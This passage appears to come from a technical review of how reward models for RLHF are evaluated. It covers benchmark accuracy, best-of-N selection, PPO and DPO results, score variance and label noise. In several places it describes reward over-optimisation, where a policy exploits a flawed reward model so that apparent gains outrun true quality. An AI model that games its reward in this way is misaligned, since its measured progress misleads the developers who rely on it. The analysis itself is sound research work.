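To test this, they repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fit better than the alternatives they tried. The close fit is somewhat surprising, because in the theory a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas real reward models generalise. The formula describes the best achievable result,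 which levels off, and doesn't predict how far quality falls when a developer optimises too hard.

Over-optimisation also appears on problems where software, rather than another reward model, checks the answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to such problems. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models showed over-optimisation, meaning that choosing from more answers eventually gave worse results. One of them, InternLM2-7B-Reward, ranked a correct program above an incorrect one only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

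Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models, or using deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced the damage. In the worked example, averaging two reward models with independent errors would halve the error variance, so true quality would account for two thirds of the apparent gain instead of half. Averaging would not remove errors that the models share.

### Benchmark accuracy and the quality of trained policies

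Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Malik and colleagues tested how well this works. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct and three incorrect answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right. They ran 113 reward models on it, then used each one to pick the best of 16 responses from a supervised-trained version of Tulu 3 8B. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the selected responses' average results on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other abilities.

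The 113 models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so 0.87 is probably too high an estimate for a developer choosing between two good reward models.

Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 of the reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, compared with 60.3 for the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B.

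| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

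The benchmark identified the reward models with reversed labels, but among the nine in the first row, a lead of almost 19 points made no visible difference. The three models built on Llama had the best benchmark and best-of-16 results, yet PPO with them gave much smaller gains. Excluding the three deliberately spoiled models, the correlation between benchmark score and result, calculated from the published figures, is +0.66 for best-of-16 selection and -0.72 for PPO. The negative correlation comes mostly from the difference between the groups, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

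Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model, so different later training was apparently enough to hurt performance. The evidence comes from only three reward models, although the gap remained with a weaker KL penalty. Reporting the best checkpoint of each PPO run may also hide differences within the first row, because a weaker reward model could produce the same peak but lead to over-optimisation sooner.

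Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare policies trained with different reward models. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team built preference pairs in which its top-scoring response was the chosen one, and used DPO to train a copy of Llama on those pairs. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine tuned models and three untuned ones.

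A tuned model's Arena score correlated most strongly, at up to 0.77, with how often its reward model had agreed with people on individual pairs of answers. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with Arena scores.

With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Both 0.77 and 0.80 are among the highest of many correlations the paper reports, so a new set of reward models would probably give lower figures. The negative result for *RewardBench* is also uncertain, because Frick and colleagues picked popular reward models that already did well on it, which left little variation for the benchmark to explain.

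### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy counts only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. For a given prompt, the policy moves in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,(r(x,y) - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of its answers. If all the answers the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, every term is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

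Suppose a policy writes good answers half the time, mediocre ones half the time and gibberish almost never. One reward model scores the three kinds 1, 0 and -1, and another scores them 1, 0.98 and -1. Both rank the three kinds correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. But the second model's reward for improving a mediocre answer to a good one is 50 times smaller. Its scores are well spread overall, but nearly all of the spread is between gibberish and everything else, and the policy can't use that difference because it almost never writes gibberish.

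*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The time the policy needs for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the reward model's scores on answers from the initial policy. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The paper also proves that a policy can improve arbitrarily more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one excellent answer a very high score. This second proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, and it doesn't show that such cases are typical.

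In their main experiment, another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. They trained Pythia-2.8B by reinforcement learning with five ordinary reward models, which differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth had ArmoRM's exact rankings but much smaller gaps between scores. All were put on a common scale, because multiplying every score by a constant would also change the variance. These are the correlations with the rise in ArmoRM's score after one pass through the prompts:

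| Property of the reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Variance of scores on the policy's answers | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | -0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | -0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The sixth reward model was perfectly accurate but designed to make learning slow, so it contributes a good deal to the negative figures. More surprisingly, policies at first learned more slowly from ArmoRM's own scores than from some of its imperfect imitations. With longer training, the policies trained on imitations stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse. A wide spread of scores speeds up learning, but accuracy matters more the longer training continues.

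How much spread matters also depends on how developers use the reward model. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for it. The DPO pairs in Frick and colleagues' experiment also depended only on the order. This may explain why accuracy was a useful predictor in both cases but a poor one for PPO. Low variance could also explain why PPO gained so little from the reward models built on Llama, but Malik and colleagues did not measure it.

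Noisy labels can narrow the spread of a reward model's scores while preserving most of its accuracy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a share of the labels in four preference datasets. With 30% reversed, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted preferences moved towards 50%. If people prefer an answer 95% of the time, reversing 30% of the labels lowers the apparent rate to 68%. The preferred answer should still score higher, but the ideal gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.94 to 0.75.

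### Where reward models and other graders disagree

A reward model that wasn't used in training can rank policies well when they are very different. Frick and colleagues had reward models and language-model judges pick winners in about 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 20 well-known chat models, then ranked the chat models by the results. The Athene-RM-70B reward model agreed with people on 66.6% of individual comparisons, but its errors largely averaged out, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the human one. GPT-4o, with the Arena-Hard judging prompt, reached 67.7% agreement and a correlation of 0.96.

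The quality of these rankings had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy later trained through DPO with each reward model. A reward model can therefore be useful for comparing finished chat models without being a good source of training labels. Two tuned copies of one model are also much harder to rank than 20 models of widely varying ability.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (August 2025) describes a test of whether a reward model or a language-model judge selects better training data when the two disagree. On a version of UltraFeedback, they ranked the responses differently for 10,000 prompts. The paper reports that DPO on the data selected by the reward model "achieved better performance", and uses this result to justify relying on reward-model scores throughout.

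The paper gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't name the judge or the measure of performance. Its usual tests are the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and four benchmarks with fixed answers. If "better" refers to the win rate, another language-model judge decided the result. If it refers to mathematics or general knowledge, the result is weak evidence of which data produced the more helpful answers. The claim is plausible but too vague to show that reward models select data better than judges do.

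The same paper offers clearer evidence elsewhere. It used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 to sort UltraFeedback responses into five levels of quality, then trained Tulu 3 8B with DPO on different combinations. These runs all used the lowest level as the rejected response:

| Level of chosen response | Mean reward-model score | Length-controlled win rate | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
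| Low | -4.90 | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| Medium | -4.18 | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| High | -3.22 | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Best | -0.93 | 36.5% | 80.4% |

Here the reward model's scores for the training data correctly predicted the order of the policies' AlpacaEval win rates, but predicted almost nothing about their performance in mathematics. The scores may track win rates because the reward model and AlpacaEval's judge favor similar qualities in a chat answer. Chance is unlikely to explain the large differences in win rate, since each result is an average of three runs.

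The result was less favourable when people voted on a policy trained on labels from an earlier version of the same reward model. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, that policy had an Arena score of 1173, against 1178 for the untuned Llama model. Three other tuned policies also scored slightly below the untuned model. Their intervals overlap with the untuned model's, so training may have made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

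| Reward model that labelled the data | Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206 to 1226) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194 to 1212) |
| None (untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 (1168 to 1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163 to 1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163 to 1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163 to 1180) |

On the usual Elo scale, the top policy would beat the untuned model in about 55% of votes. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced a clearly better policy than the 20-billion-parameter version did, although the larger reward model was slightly more accurate on questions with checkable answers (63% against 60%).

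In Frick and colleagues' experiment, people saw a clear gain in only four of the nine policies trained with DPO. All nine would probably have shown a gain if each had been scored by the reward model whose choices it was trained on, because DPO had pushed it towards responses that model scored highly. The paper does not report those scores.

Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with each of four public reward models, then measured how much the training reward and ArmoRM's score rose for each policy. RM-Gemma-2B was the weakest of the four on *RewardBench*, but it had the widest spread of scores for every starting model and produced the largest rise in its own score. Someone choosing the run with the largest gain in training reward would therefore have chosen the one trained with RM-Gemma-2B. By ArmoRM's score, other reward models produced better policies, and the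 best choice varied with the starting model.

Part of that disagreement comes from scoring each policy with a different reward, as Meng and colleagues did with SimPO and DPO. Putting the reward models on a common scale does not make them measure the same thing. ArmoRM is also a reward model, so the experiment shows that two automatic graders disagree, but not which one people would agree with.

A reward model and an LLM judge can also disagree when a single reward model grades both policies. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, SimPO beat DPO under the Skywork reward model but had a slightly lower length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The reward model compared the two policies directly, whereas AlpacaEval compared each with a fixed baseline and adjusted for length. The AlpacaEval gap is also small enough to be due to chance.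 If both graders judged the same pairs of answers, human ratings of the pairs they disagreed on would show which grader was closer to human preferences.
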